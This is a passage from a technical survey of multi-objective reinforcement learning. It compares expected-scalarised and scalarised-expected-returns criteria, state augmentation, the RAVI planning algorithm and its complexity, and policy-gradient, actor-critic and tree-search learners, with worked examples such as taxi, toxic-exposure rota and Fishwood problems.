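The even mix is the best of all policies under SER. The two average totals add up to at most 10 under any policy, because the lopsided actions yield ten units and the balanced one yields eight. The sum of the logarithms is the logarithm of the product, and two positive numbers that add up to at most 10 have a product of at most 25, which they reach only at (5,5). Under ESR, the mix is no better than the actions it consists of, because every episode is still lopsided.

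With a scalar reward, the value of a coin flip between two plans is the average of the plans' values, so it can never beat both, even if the state includes the accrued return or the whole history. Under SER, however, the coin flip scores log 25, while each plan scores log 9.

A scalar reward can at best make the even mix one of several optimal policies. If the reward is the sum of the two objectives, both lopsided actions get 10 and the balanced one gets 8. The even mix is then optimal, but so is always taking (9,1), which has a lower SER than the balanced action.

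The same example shows a limit on which preferences an ESR utility can capture. Rodriguez-Soto states that a complete and transitive preference over return distributions always has a utility function with exactly the same best policies, provided that a best policy exists in each state. Ranking the example's policies by SER gives such a preference, with the even mix as the only best policy. But if the even mix maximises E[u(G)], each lopsided action does too, so no utility function has exactly the same best policies. The proof assigns each return distribution an expected utility independently, which isn't possible because the choice of u determines all of them.

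Under ESR, an agent may need to remember its past rewards, but it never needs to randomise. An agent under SER may need to randomise, and if it can, it doesn't need memory, at least in the discounted setting. For that setting, Rodriguez-Soto shows that every policy has the same average return vector as some state-only policy, which may be random. Memory can still help under SER if the designer rules out random choices.

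*AETDICE* illustrates the contrast with a simulated taxi that has 50 steps to serve two groups of passengers in distant parts of a grid and can carry only one passenger at a time. Over 100 episodes, the policy trained for ESR consistently served both groups. The policy trained for SER served only one group in each episode and balanced the two groups only across episodes. When the taxi had served the first group three times by the middle of an episode, the ESR policy switched to the second group, while the SER policy continued with the first.

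### Keeping the outer function outside

*AETDICE* combines both criteria in one form, G(E[F(return)]), where G now denotes the outer function rather than the return. The inner function F can give several utilities for each episode.

| Inner function F | Outer function G | Criterion | Is a scalar reward enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Linear | Weighted sum | Yes, on the given state |
| Nonlinear | Linear | ESR | Yes, on the augmented state |
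| Linear | Nonlinear | SER | Not in general |
| Nonlinear | Nonlinear | Both at once | Not in general |

In the augmented process, the agent receives a vector of utility differences at each step, with one component per utility, and these vectors add up to F(return) over each episode. This leaves an SER problem, because G is still applied after averaging over episodes.

If F produces a single utility and G is strictly increasing, the outer function G does not change which policies are optimal, because maximising G(E[F]) is the same as maximising E[F]. G can create a trade-off that no scalar reward expresses only when it combines at least two averages.

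To handle such trade-offs, *AETDICE* optimises how often the agent takes each action in each augmented state. The average utilities are linear in these frequencies, so maximising a concave G of these averages is a convex problem. But the frequencies have to be chosen together, because the value of another trip for the first group depends on what the taxi does in all its other episodes, which a Bellman equation for a single episode leaves out.

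In one experiment, a simulated four-legged robot had two objectives, movement in each of two perpendicular directions. With equal weights on the two totals, it moved diagonally. With an exponential F, which rewards doing a lot of one thing, and a linear outer function G, it always went in the same direction. When G was a sum of logarithms instead, it went in one direction in 67% of episodes and the other in 33%.

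An outer function can also weaken a safety condition. When *AETDICE* trained the walking robot on its efficiency ratio with very little weight on distance, the robot often collapsed. Adding a second utility for staying safe, with a threshold at 80% of the highest possible safety return, stopped the collapses. But in the formula for the combined objective, the logarithm applies to the average margin above the threshold, so a policy could score well and still fall in some episodes if the others kept the average high enough. A logarithm inside the average would penalise each bad episode separately.

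### Harm on several timescales

Mertens and colleagues argue that real problems can require the per-step criterion, ESR and SER all at once, and that existing methods can't combine them. Their test case is a monthly rota for three employees and three tasks involving a toxic substance. Each day the agent assigns one task to each employee. The dose is the task's toxicity times one minus the employee's skill, plus some noise, and never below zero. Without the noise, the daily doses are:

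| | Task 1 (toxicity 70) | Task 2 (toxicity 25) | Task 3 (toxicity 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee 1 (skill 0.75) | 17.5 | 6.25 | 2.5 |
| Employee 2 (skill 0.60) | 28 | 10 | 4 |
| Employee 3 (skill 0.20) | 56 | 20 | 8 |

The daily utility is S-shaped and drops from nearly 1 to nearly 0 around a dose of 25. The monthly utility has a similar shape and drops around a total of 400 over the 30 days. Both are summed over the three employees. The study applies the daily utility at each step and the monthly one either to each month's totals (ESR) or to the average totals (SER), with a different learning algorithm for each criterion. The combined objective multiplies all three scores, and for this the study uses an evolution strategy, which tries random variations of a policy and moves towards the better ones. Each experiment ran with three random seeds, and the comparison uses 50 test runs per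 method.

The four agents learned quite different policies. The per-step agent mostly left people on the tasks that matched their skill. The ESR agent rotated them so that everyone ended up near 400, though it sometimes exceeded the daily limit. The SER agent protected employees 1 and 2 to the detriment of employee 3, and the combined agent gave employee 3 the most toxic task even more often. Mertens and colleagues conclude that the timescales require different policies and that optimising for them together produces yet another.

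The published formulas cast doubt on this reading. A rota that leaves everyone at exactly 400 has a monthly utility of 1.5, while a fixed schedule with employee 3 on task 1, employee 1 on task 2 and employee 2 on task 3 has a monthly utility of about 1.98. Noise has little effect on the fixed schedule's monthly totals, so its utility is nearly the same under ESR and SER. The ESR agent therefore settled on a clearly suboptimal policy for ESR, and the contrast with the SER agent probably comes from the training methods.

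The combined result has the same problem. Without noise, leaving everyone on the task that matches their skill scores about 10.9 on the product of the three utilities, against 7.9 for keeping employee 3 on the most toxic task. Noise narrows the gap, but matching tasks to skills still scores higher. Mertens and colleagues call the study an illustrative proof of concept. Exact examples, like the one with the logarithms, still prove that ESR and SER can require different policies.

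They also read the sacrifice of employee 3 as a sign that the problem is too hard, and the arithmetic supports this. Dividing each employee's monthly total by one minus their skill and summing the results always gives 3,150, the total toxicity of the three tasks over 30 days. If all three employees stayed at the limit of 400, the sum would be only 3,100, so without noise the employer can't quite keep everyone within the limit. The best equal split is about 406 each.

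An agent can combine the criteria, although Mertens and colleagues call combining their three methods "infeasible" because each applies its utility over a different stretch of time. The agent can add up the daily utilities as it goes and store the sum as one more component of the accrued return. At the end of the month it has the three dose totals and the sum of the daily utilities, and the episode's utility can be any function of these four numbers, including a product. Mertens and colleagues come close to this idea when they note that agents using successor features, which learn expected sums of chosen features of each step, can accrue the per-step utility as an extra feature. If the designer only adds the daily and monthly utilities, the agent does not need to remember the daily sum.

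The construction also covers longer periods, provided they are finite. The paper suggests total exposure over about 90 days as a possible fourth timescale, between ESR and SER. A designer could make the episode 90 days long and track two sets of totals, one for the current month and one for the whole period. If the concern is the dose a particular worker actually receives over two years, a two-year episode makes that an ESR problem too, but the state is larger and there are fewer episodes to learn from.

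The construction doesn't cover a utility of the average over repeated episodes. This objective fits the form G(E[F(return)]), with the dose totals among the averages and the S-shaped curve in the outer function G. But the method in *AETDICE* requires G to be concave, and an S-shaped curve isn't, so the method isn't guaranteed to find the best policy for this problem.

### The dispute over scalar reward

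In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) proposed that intelligence and its associated abilities serve the maximisation of reward, a single number at each time step. They write that such a reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives, as well as risk-seeking and risk-averse utilities. One of their examples is AlphaZero, a program that learned Go from a terminal utility reward, which is zero until the last move and then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. They distinguish their proposal from the older "reward hypothesis" that rewards can represent all goals. Multi-objective problems are mainly relevant to the older hypothesis.

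Researchers in multi-objective learning objected that a weighted sum rules out some desirable policies, and that a scalar reward fixes the trade-off between objectives in advance. If fuel becomes expensive, a self-driving car trained on one blended reward has to be retrained, while a car that has learned about fuel, time and comfort separately can switch to another policy. Vamplew and colleagues also treat ordinary reinforcement learning as a special case of multi-objective learning, rather than the reverse, with one objective and a utility function that leaves the return unchanged.

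The two sides are partly arguing about different claims. One claim is that the objective can be expressed as some scalar reward on some enlarged state. The construction proves this for ESR, but it is false for SER with a nonlinear outer function. The ESR result supports what Silver and colleagues write about risk, since attitudes to risk are nonlinear utilities of a single total. Enlarging the state fits their setting because their agents can already act on everything they have observed so far.

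A stronger claim, that a scalar reward exists on the given state, fails even for ESR. Under any such reward, some state-only policy is among the best, but in the two-step problem every state-only policy has half the attainable ESR. Skalse and Abate studied this limitation in general. According to Rodriguez-Soto, their condition is that the objective has a linear utility representation. They also prove that no scalar reward can represent lexicographic preferences, in which any gain on the first objective outweighs every gain on the second. The difficulty with such preferences is ranking every policy. A large enough weight on the first objective is enough to find the best policy in one particular finite problem.

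Rodriguez-Soto reports a finding by Subramani and colleagues (2024) about policies that depend only on the given state. For any ESR objective, some SER objective ranks these policies the same way, but some SER objectives produce rankings that no ESR objective can match. The matching SER objective can be built by giving the agent a separate reward component for each pair of state and action. The average return then records how often the policy takes each action in each state. This determines what the policy does in every state it visits, and therefore its ESR, so an outer function can map the average return to the policy's ESR. The construction is not much help to a designer, who would need a huge reward vector and would have to know each policy's ESR already.

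They conjectured that the result might extend to policies with memory. The two-step problem is a counterexample if rewards depend only on the given state and action. Consider one policy that flips a coin in the middle state and another that remembers the first reward. Both take each action equally often there, so their average returns are the same for any such rewards. Every SER objective therefore ranks them as equal, but their ESRs are 2 and 4, respectively.

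The construction also doesn't support the claim that a designer need only supply a scalar. Someone has to define the reward vector, choose u, and write the code that updates the accrued return. The agent also has to observe that return, in use as well as in training. In the two-step problem with the minimum as utility, the scalar reward after the first step is zero whether the agent received (4,0) or (0,4). An agent that perfectly remembered its states, actions and scalar rewards would still not know which action to take next, and would score 2, the same as an agent with no memory. The scalar is enough to learn from only if the agent also observes the separate totals.

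Silver and colleagues point out that, in principle, a suitably chosen reward can encode any behaviour, but one must already know the behaviour to choose the reward. The utility-difference reward is more useful because a designer can write it down from r and u without knowing the best policy. But it is specific to one u. If the mining company in Vamplew and colleagues' example revises its estimate of the damage to its reputation, it needs a new scalar reward, and the agent needs either more training or a set of policies it has learned in advance.

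### Why the reduction does not settle safety

Critics of scalar reward also argue on safety grounds that an agent that maximises one number has no reason to avoid harm that the number leaves out, and may do more harm as it becomes more capable. They recommend making safety or ethics a separate objective. Vamplew (2024), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, similarly argues that scalar rewards may be a poor way to align AI systems when values or groups of people conflict.

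Under ESR, the reduction removes one version of this argument. An agent that maximises the expected utility of a reward vector has the same optimal policies as an agent that maximises the matching scalar reward on the augmented state, so if one is dangerous when it performs optimally, the other is too. Neither agent accounts for a harm that is missing from the reward vector, and a penalty for flooding restrains both if u depends on it.

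Vamplew and colleagues also concede that changing the reward could achieve the same thing as their utility −|ω − G|. They see the advantage of a separate utility function as being able to learn policies for many values of ω and compare them. The agent is still a maximiser. It gains nothing by deliberately exceeding ω, but it gains by making its total more certain to be close to ω, and the utility puts no limit on what it does to achieve this.

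A reward vector makes it easier for people to see the trade-offs and change them. This may well lead to safer systems, but that depends on how people choose u. In the study by Mertens and colleagues, each employee's dose was a separate objective, yet the sum of the three monthly utilities still favoured giving employee 3 the most toxic task every day. Taking the smallest of the three utilities instead would give that rota a score of almost zero and the equal split about 0.47.

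## What the larger state costs: proofs and planning computations

Adding the accrued return to the state restores the Bellman equation but makes the state space much larger. Suppose each reward lies between 0 and 1 and an episode has T steps. Each objective's total lies between 0 and T, so a grid of width α has about T/α values per objective and (T/α)^d for d objectives. With T = 100 and α = 1, there are about 10,000 accrued returns for two objectives, a million for three and 100 million for four. A tabular planner needs a value for each accrued return in every environment state at every time step.

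The formula gives an upper limit, since some totals never occur. For example, a taxi that needs six steps per trip can't deliver 100 passengers in 100 steps. But the number of combinations still grows exponentially with the number of objectives. With only 20 reachable totals per objective, five objectives give 3.2 million combinations.

### Why discounting forces a planner to round

Without discounting, an agent that earns 0 or 1 at each of 20 steps can end with only 21 different totals, because the order of the rewards doesn't matter. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, each of the 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible reward sequences gives a different total.

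If two sequences last differ at step n, multiplying the difference between their totals by 10ⁿ makes the terms from earlier steps multiples of 10. The term from step n becomes 9ⁿ or −9ⁿ, which isn't a multiple of 10, so the difference can't be zero.

A table of exact discounted totals would be about as large as a table of complete reward histories, so the planner has to treat nearby totals as equal.

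### Reward-Aware Value Iteration

Peng and colleagues do this in an algorithm called Reward-Aware Value Iteration, or RAVI. It needs a model of the environment, meaning the transition probabilities and the reward vectors, and it applies the recursion from their proof on a grid. With k steps left, the update is

V(s, z, k) = maxₐ Σ P(s′|s,a) V(s′, f(z + γ^(T−k) R(s,a)), k − 1)

where f rounds each total down to a multiple of α. The algorithm first sets V(s, z, 0) = u(z) at every grid point. It then computes all the values for k = 1, then for k = 2, and so on up to T, and stores the best action for each combination of s, z and k. When the agent acts, it keeps a record of its totals with the same rounding rule and looks up the action.

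The paper's smallest example is a taxi with three steps left. A ride in neighbourhood A earns (1,0), a ride in neighbourhood B earns (0,1), and driving from one to the other takes a step. The taxi starts in A. Suppose the utility is the smaller of the two totals. With one step left, a ride in B is worth 1 if the taxi has already collected (1,0), and 0 if it has collected nothing. With two steps left in A, driving to B is worth 1 if the taxi has already taken a ride in A, and 0 if it hasn't. So with three steps left, the taxi should take a ride in A, drive to B, and take a ride there.

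Rounding makes the agent's record fall behind its true totals. Each step lowers each recorded total by less than α, so after T steps the record is short by less than Tα per objective, or dTα over all objectives. Let δ be a change in the totals, summed over objectives, that is too small to move u by ε. With a grid width of

α = δ/(dT)

the utility of the record is always within ε of the true utility. RAVI finds the best policy for the recorded totals, and the best policy for the true totals would score at most ε less on the record than in reality. If u never falls when a total rises, the agent's true utility is at least as high as its recorded one, so the whole loss is below ε. For other utility functions this argument gives 2ε.

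Peng and colleagues arrive at the same α by induction. They first show that the best achievable value is as smooth as u, because an agent can follow the same plan from two nearby accrued returns. Each rounding then adds an error of at most ε, so with k steps left the computed value is within kε of the best. To keep the total error within ε, they need an error of at most ε/T per step, so they replace δ with δ/T. This works for a utility with a bounded slope, but for the square root of a total, dividing the error by T requires dividing δ by T². Adding up the rounding errors directly, as above, justifies their choice of α for such utilities too.

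The guarantee requires many grid points. When utility is the smallest of several totals, δ equals ε, because the minimum never changes by more than the largest change in any total. The table gives the number of grid points for 100 steps at a grid width of α = 1 and at the width that guarantees a loss below 1.

| Objectives | Grid points at α = 1 | Guaranteed width | Grid points at that width |
|---|---|---|---|
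| 2 | 10,000 | 0.005 | 4 × 10⁸ |
| 3 | 1 million | 0.0033 | 2.7 × 10¹³ |
| 4 | 100 million | 0.0025 | 2.6 × 10¹⁸ |
| 5 | 10 billion | 0.002 | 3.1 × 10²³ |

Reducing the permitted loss to 0.1 would multiply the last column by another 10^d.

With a threshold utility there is no guarantee, since an arbitrarily small error in a total can move the utility from 1 to 0. Suppose an episode has ten steps, one objective and no discounting, and the utility is 1 if the total reaches 7. A safe plan earns 0.7 at every step and reaches the target exactly. A gamble has a 0.01 chance of earning 1 at every step and otherwise earns nothing for the whole episode. On any grid finer than 0.3 that does not contain 0.7, the recorded total of the safe plan falls short of 7. RAVI then gives the safe plan a value of 0, picks the gamble, and loses 0.99 in expected utility. A finer grid does not reduce this loss if it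 still omits 0.7.

A designer can get a weaker guarantee by lowering the target by Tα before planning. The resulting policy reaches the lowered target at least as often as any policy reaches the original one. With α = 0.01, the target in the example becomes 6.9 and RAVI returns the safe plan.

### The running time

Peng and colleagues give a running time of order |S|²|A|(T/α)^d, where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. Their pseudocode does more work than this. For each k from 1 to T, it goes through a grid with about (T − k)/α values per objective, and at each grid point it goes through every state, action and next state. Summing over k gives roughly

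|S|²|A| (T/α)^d × T/(d + 1)

For 100 steps, the extra factor is about 33 with two objectives and 20 with four. The main conclusion still holds, because the computation time is polynomial in T and 1/α for a fixed number of objectives. But because the guarantee requires α to shrink as T grows, the time rises steeply with T. With two objectives, doubling the episode length multiplies the time by 32, whereas the stated formula would give 16.

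Much of this work can run in parallel, since the values for k depend only on those for k − 1. On an NVIDIA A100 graphics processor, RAVI ran about 560 times as fast as a version on a 16-core desktop processor. With 100 grid values per objective, each added objective multiplies the number of grid points by 100, so this speed-up can offset the extra work of one more objective but not two.

### Experiments with a known model

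The tests use two simulated worlds, each on a 15-by-15 grid. In Taxi, the agent has 100 steps to serve between two and five queues of passengers, with one objective per queue and room for one passenger at a time. In Scavenger, it has 20 steps to collect up to six resources while avoiding enemies, which occupy a third of the cells. The main runs use no discounting, and each method ran from ten random initial set-ups.

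Four other methods serve as baselines. One applies Q-learning to an equally weighted sum of the objectives. Two others find a good policy for each objective separately and follow each for an equal share of the episode. One of these learns the policies, and the other computes them from the model.

The fourth, Welfare Q-Learning, comes from *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Peng and colleagues, 2022). It avoids the large table by storing one estimated vector of future rewards for each environment state and action. The agent then picks the action that maximizes the utility of the accrued return plus this vector. Fan and colleagues prove that the estimates converge, but one vector per state and action can't represent the different continuations that are best for different accrued returns.

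The table gives the average geometric mean of the totals in Taxi. This utility, also known as Nash welfare, is zero if any queue gets no service.

| Queues | RAVI | Fixed shares, computed | Fixed shares, learned | Welfare Q-Learning | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.56 | 6.41 | 5.14 | 5.34 | 0 |
| 3 | 5.00 | 3.46 | 3.25 | 2.80 | 0 |
| 4 | 2.19 | 1.12 | 0.58 | 1.60 | 0 |
| 5 | 2.31 | 0 | 0 | 1.18 | 0 |

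In Scavenger, one utility is the number of resources minus the cube of any damage beyond 2. RAVI averaged 3.40 on it, and the best baseline averaged 1.44. Across both worlds and all utility functions, RAVI had the highest average in 19 of 22 comparisons.

The other three comparisons are odd. With two queues and the smaller total as utility, RAVI scored 3.00 and the computed fixed shares scored 4.07, but no baseline should beat RAVI in these comparisons. The rewards are whole numbers and there is no discounting, so a grid of width 1 involves no rounding and RAVI should find the best possible policy.

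RAVI's other scores show that 3.00 was not the best possible result if the runs used the same maps. With two queues, RAVI also maximised a generalised mean with exponent −10, which is close to the minimum, and scored 5.279 in every run. Totals of 5 and 6 give this score, and no pair with a minimum below 4.9 can reach it, so RAVI had already found a policy whose smaller total was 5.

A probable explanation is that the runs tracked totals only up to some limit, which differed between utility functions and was sometimes too low. *Nonlinear Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning with Provable Guarantees* (Peng and Fain, 2023), a longer version of the same work, lists the hours for each run. With five queues, RAVI took 0.04 hours for one utility function and 118.63 hours for another, although the choice of utility should hardly affect the time on identical grids. If the limit was sometimes too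 low, the published scores understate what planning on the full augmented state can achieve.

Peng and Fain also tried coarser grids. At α = 1.5, the geometric mean with two queues fell only from 7.56 to 7.08, but at α = 2 and above every Taxi score was zero. They attribute this to the scarcity of rewards in Taxi. A delivery is worth 1, and on a grid of width 2 a total of 1 rounds to 0, so the record never leaves zero and all actions look equally good. Always rounding down would have the same effect at α = 1.5, so the code probably rounds to the nearest grid point.

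In further tests with a discount factor of 0.999 in Taxi and 0.99 in Scavenger, grid widths between 0.4 and 1.2 often gave better policies than the baselines. By the paper's calculation, guaranteeing a loss below 1 would require a width of 0.0025. Policy quality did not fall steadily as the grid became coarser, so a designer can't infer the error from the grid width alone. The worst-case bound is probably very pessimistic for problems like these, but two small environments are weak evidence about other problems.

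### What planning leaves open

RAVI's scores show that some policies in these worlds balance the objectives within each episode, and that simple alternatives do much worse. The scores provide little evidence about whether an agent could learn such policies from experience, because RAVI planned with transition probabilities and rewards it was given in advance, whereas most of the baselines had to learn.

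Both worlds are also deterministic, as Peng and Fain acknowledge. From a known start, the best plan is then a fixed list of actions, and an agent with a step counter could carry it out without looking at its accrued return. The experiments therefore test the planner, but not in environments where the agent needs its accrued return because random outcomes determine which objective has fallen behind.

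For unknown environments, Peng and colleagues combine RAVI with E³, an exploration algorithm by Kearns and Singh. The agent tries its least-used action in each unfamiliar state until it has good estimates of the transition probabilities there. It then runs RAVI on the familiar part of the environment. If the resulting policy is close enough to the best achievable value, the algorithm stops. Otherwise, the agent goes to unfamiliar states. They prove that the number of actions taken and the computing time are polynomial in everything except the number of objectives.

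The number of visits the algorithm requires to each state is polynomial but impractically large. It grows with the fourth power of |S||A|T times the highest possible utility divided by ε. For 225 states, five actions, 100 steps and a permitted loss of a tenth of the highest utility, this comes to around 10²⁵ visits per state, before constant factors. The algorithm must also be given the best achievable value in advance to decide when to stop. The paper reports no test of the algorithm.

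### What no algorithm can avoid

A better algorithm might avoid the huge table, but complexity theory limits what it can achieve. Fan and colleagues prove that maximising the expected geometric mean is APX-hard, even in a deterministic environment, so for some constant factor above 1, no polynomial-time algorithm can always come within that factor of the best policy unless P = NP.

The proof starts from a problem that was already known to be APX-hard, namely dividing indivisible items among people so that the geometric mean of their shares' values is as high as possible. It turns the items into a chain of states. In the state for item j, the agent chooses which person receives it, and the reward vector contains that person's value for the item and zeros elsewhere. The agent then moves on to the next item. Each policy corresponds to a division of the items with the same geometric mean, so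 a good planner for the chain would also solve the division problem. (The proof ignores discounting, but dividing each reward by its discount weight takes care of that.)

The theorem is consistent with RAVI's guarantee because RAVI's running time is exponential in the number of objectives, and the chain has one objective per person, so that number grows with the problem. If P ≠ NP, the theorem rules out a general method that stays fast as objectives are added.

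Exact planning is hard even with two objectives when rewards can be large numbers. Suppose a planner divides items between two people who agree on each item's value, and the utility is the smaller of their totals. An exact plan would then show whether the items can be split into two piles of equal value, which is an NP-complete problem. A table of possible totals solves it quickly when the values are small whole numbers, but the table grows in proportion to the values.

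In Fan and colleagues' chain, the agent visits each state once and nothing is random, so the best policy can ignore the accrued return, but finding that policy is still hard. An agent may be able to act without tracking the accrued return even though the planner needs it to compare plans.

By contrast, Fan and colleagues note that the geometric mean of the expected rewards, an SER objective, can be maximised efficiently if the policy can randomise. Randomising makes the items effectively divisible, because a coin flip gives each of two people half an item on average.

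In *The Odds of Staying on Budget*, Haase and Kiefer (2014) study single-objective decision processes with whole-number costs. They ask whether some strategy makes the total cost meet a given condition with at least a given probability. The condition may combine several limits, such as a minimum and a maximum. In ESR terms, the utility is 1 if the total meets the condition and 0 otherwise. In one of their examples, a traveller wants a probability above 0.9 of getting from Copenhagen to Kyoto within 15 hours.

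They prove that the general problem is EXP-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems solvable in exponential time. Some of those problems provably need more than polynomial time, so this one does too, whether or not P equals NP. If the process never returns to a state, the problem is PSPACE-complete, so a polynomial-time method is very unlikely but not ruled out. Minimising the expected total cost takes only polynomial time, so the difficulty comes from the threshold.

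These results measure time against the length of the problem's description, with numbers written in binary. A budget of a billion takes about 30 binary digits to write down, but the augmented state may need a billion different totals. Haase and Kiefer point out that the augmented process can be used to solve the problem in time polynomial in the budget itself. For the traveller, 15 hours is only 900 minutes, which a computer can handle easily.

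The planner can also treat all costs above the largest limit in the condition as one value, because further cost no longer affects the utility. Such a cap is safe for any utility that is flat beyond some point, but not for the smaller of two totals or their geometric mean, because a higher total can still increase the utility.

State augmentation takes exponential time in the worst case, but Haase and Kiefer's theorem implies that every correct method for general conditions of this kind must take more than polynomial time. The theorem covers only exact answers, so it doesn't rule out faster methods that approximate, for example by lowering a target slightly.

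### When the agent can ignore its accrued return

The accrued return matters only if it can change the ranking of the possible futures. Two accrued returns z and z′ can share an entry in the table if, for every future x,

u(z + x) = a·u(z′ + x) + b

for some positive number a and some number b. Multiplying all utilities by a and adding b does not change which action has the highest average.

A linear utility w·G satisfies this equation for any two accrued returns, with a = 1 and b = w·(z − z′).

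So does the exponential utility −exp(−w·G), with b = 0 and a = exp(−w·(z − z′)). Without discounting, a planner can work on the environment state and the number of steps left. If M(s, k) is the lowest achievable average of exp(−w·future) with k steps left, then M(s, 0) = 1 and

M(s, k) = minₐ Σ P(s′|s,a) exp(−w·R(s,a)) M(s′, k − 1)

This recursion multiplies by a factor at each step instead of adding a reward as the Bellman equation does, so ordinary Q-learning software would need a modified update to solve it.

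With discounting, the agent needs to know the time step again, even when the accrued return is irrelevant. Suppose there is a single objective with w = 1, and the agent chooses between a sure reward of 1 and an even chance of 0 or 3. On the first step, the average of exp(−reward), where lower is better, is 0.37 for the sure reward and 0.52 for the gamble, so the sure reward is better. At step 10 with γ = 0.9, the rewards count for about a third as much, and the averages are 0.71 and 0.68, so the gamble is better.

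The only continuous utilities for which the accrued return never matters in any environment are constants, linear functions and exponentials of a weighted sum. The exponential may also have a positive sign, in which case the agent seeks risk. Other utilities still allow partial savings. If u is any function of a weighted sum w·G, the agent needs to track only the number w·z, and the grid has T/α points instead of (T/α)^d, up to the scale of the weights. If u is the smaller of two totals, only the difference between the totals so far matters, because adding the same amount to both raises the utility of every future equally. The same argument saves one dimension for the minimum of any number of totals.

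Some environments also make the accrued return unnecessary, whatever the utility. In the deterministic environments that Vamplew and Foale mention, the state (with a step counter, if the agent can revisit states) determines the accrued return, but only if every episode starts in the same state. Suppose half the episodes begin in a state that gives a reward of (4,0) on the way to the middle state of the two-step problem, and the other half begin in a state that gives (0,4). Every move is deterministic, but the agent again reaches the middle state with different totals and needs to know which one it has.

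Vamplew and Foale add that value-based methods such as multi-objective Q-learning may use the accrued return even in deterministic environments. In these environments, the best policy is a function of the state, but the agent stores estimates of future reward vectors rather than the policy itself. To choose an action, it has to add the accrued return to each estimate and compare the utilities of the sums, as in Welfare Q-Learning.

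If all reward comes on the final step, the accrued return is zero at every decision, and the designer can use the utility of the final reward vector as the scalar reward. But if the vector return is discounted and episodes vary in length, the agent still needs the time step, because a vector r received at step t yields utility u(γᵗr), so the best final action can depend on t.

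## Learning experiments when the utility function is known

Unlike a planner such as RAVI, a learner has to improve by trying actions. If it knows u, it can run a standard algorithm on the augmented state with the utility as its reward. Most researchers instead built new algorithms that keep the rewards as vectors and apply u inside the learning rule. Recent experiments have started to compare the two approaches, and the standard algorithms have performed fairly well.

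### Scoring whole episodes

The policy-gradient method of Roijers and colleagues is called Expected Utility Policy Gradient, or EUPG. A neural network gives each action a probability π(a|s,z,t). After an episode, the method adjusts the network to lower

loss = −Σ u(z + future) log π(a|s,z,t)

where the sum runs over the steps of the episode and a is the action the agent took.

Past rewards enter this formula twice, once inside u and once as an input to the policy. Roijers and colleagues tested whether both uses are necessary by training agents with both, either one, or neither on two problems, and averaged the results over 16 runs.

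In the first problem, a cook gathers fish and then wood. Policies that took z as input did much better than those that did not. A version that took z as input but scored only u(future) learned faster at first, then levelled off, and the full method slowly overtook it. Scoring only the future is flawed here because once the cook has left the river for good, the future contains no fish, so u(future) is zero whatever the cook does in the forest.

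The second problem was randomly generated, with 100 states, eight actions and four objectives, and its utility included the squares of two totals. Including past rewards in u was essential, but giving the policy z as an input made little difference to the final score and slowed learning. Roijers and colleagues attribute this to the randomness of the problem. The totals at a given time step were probably much the same in every episode, so the policy could already roughly infer z from t. They conclude that both parts are necessary, though each problem strongly supports only one of them.

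EUPG's main weakness is noise. Every action in an episode gets the same weight, so if 99 good actions and one bad one lead to a high utility, the method reinforces all 100. The bad action's effect becomes visible only over many episodes. The method also discards each batch of episodes after one update, because its formula holds only for episodes that the current policy produced.

### Judging each step

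An actor-critic method reduces this noise with a second network, the critic, which predicts how the rest of the episode will go. The multi-objective categorical actor-critic, or MOCAC, which Reymond and colleagues published in 2023, has a critic that predicts a distribution. It lays a grid over the possible future vector returns and gives each grid point x a probability. The expected utility at time t is then

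Σ P(x) u(z + γᵗx)

where the sum runs over the grid points. The method weights each action by how much this number rises or falls from one step to the next, so a single bad action in a good episode counts against itself.

A critic can also predict the final utility directly, as a single number. In *Multi-Objective Utility Actor Critic with Utility Critic for Nonlinear Utility Function*, Peng, Pauwels and Baier (2025) train such a critic on the state and the accrued return. Their stated key insight is in effect the augmented process with the terminal utility reward. Their method, MOUAC, also averages the critic's predictions over all later states of an episode to steady the estimate.

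They tested it on Fishwood, a benchmark version of the cook's problem. Each episode has 13 steps, with chances of 0.25 for a fish and 0.65 for a piece of wood. MOUAC averaged about 1.4. MOCAC averaged about 1.3 in their runs, though its creators had reported 1.4. These scores leave little room for improvement. Working backwards from the last step shows that a cook who starts at the river and moves to the forest only once can average about 1.34, and extra trips probably add little.

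The second test, LadderWorld, has two parallel tracks. Moving forward earns (1,0) on one track and (0,1) on the other, switching tracks incurs a small penalty in both objectives, and moves sometimes go wrong. The utility in the main comparisons rewards balance between the two totals. MOUAC did best. MOCAC learned quickly, then got stuck and finished below EUPG. In a separate comparison, mean results over five runs suggested that both the critic and the averaging helped.

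In these two small tests, a critic that outputs one number did at least as well as one that outputs a distribution, and it has fewer settings to tune. However, Peng, Pauwels and Baier leave the time step out of their extended state, even though the cook's best action depends on how many steps remain.

### Searching with a simulator

An agent with a simulator can try out possible futures before each move. Monte Carlo tree search does this by building a tree of actions and outcomes. It follows the most promising branches, adds a new branch, finishes the episode with random actions and records the result along the path it took.

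Hayes, Reymond and colleagues (2022) adapted this to ESR with one change in *Monte Carlo Tree Search Algorithms for Risk-Aware and Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*. Their first algorithm, NLU-MCTS, adds the rewards already collected to those from the simulated future, applies u to the sum, and records the result. The tree has a separate branch for each combination of observation and reward, so every node has a definite accrued return. The search chooses branches by their average utility so far plus a bonus for those it has rarely tried.

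The second algorithm, distributional Monte Carlo tree search (DMCTS), explores differently. Despite its name, it keeps several estimates of each action's expected utility rather than a distribution of returns. Each estimate is a running total divided by a count. After a simulation, the algorithm flips a coin for each estimate. On heads, it adds the new utility to the total and 1 to the count. For example, if the new utility is 8, heads changes an estimate of 12/4 = 3 to 20/5 = 4, and tails leaves it at 3. To choose an action, the search draws one estimate per action at random and follows the action with the highest draw. Actions with little data have widely scattered estimates, so they sometimes have the highest draw and are tried again.

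Hayes, Reymond and colleagues report that both algorithms beat the earlier state of the art for ESR. They used EUPG as a benchmark, but the comparison is uneven because tree search runs many simulated episodes before each real action, while EUPG has no simulator. An agent could instead learn a model of its environment. Röpke, Roijers and colleagues do this for a known utility function in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Objective Environments with a Distributional Critic*.

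### Why average vectors mislead a learner

Many multi-objective versions of Q-learning, including Fan and colleagues' Welfare Q-Learning, average reward vectors before applying u, although ESR requires the reverse order. Vamplew and colleagues call the resulting errors value function interference. Averaging very different returns can produce a vector that may not occur in any episode, and the utility of that vector can be far from the average utility of the returns.

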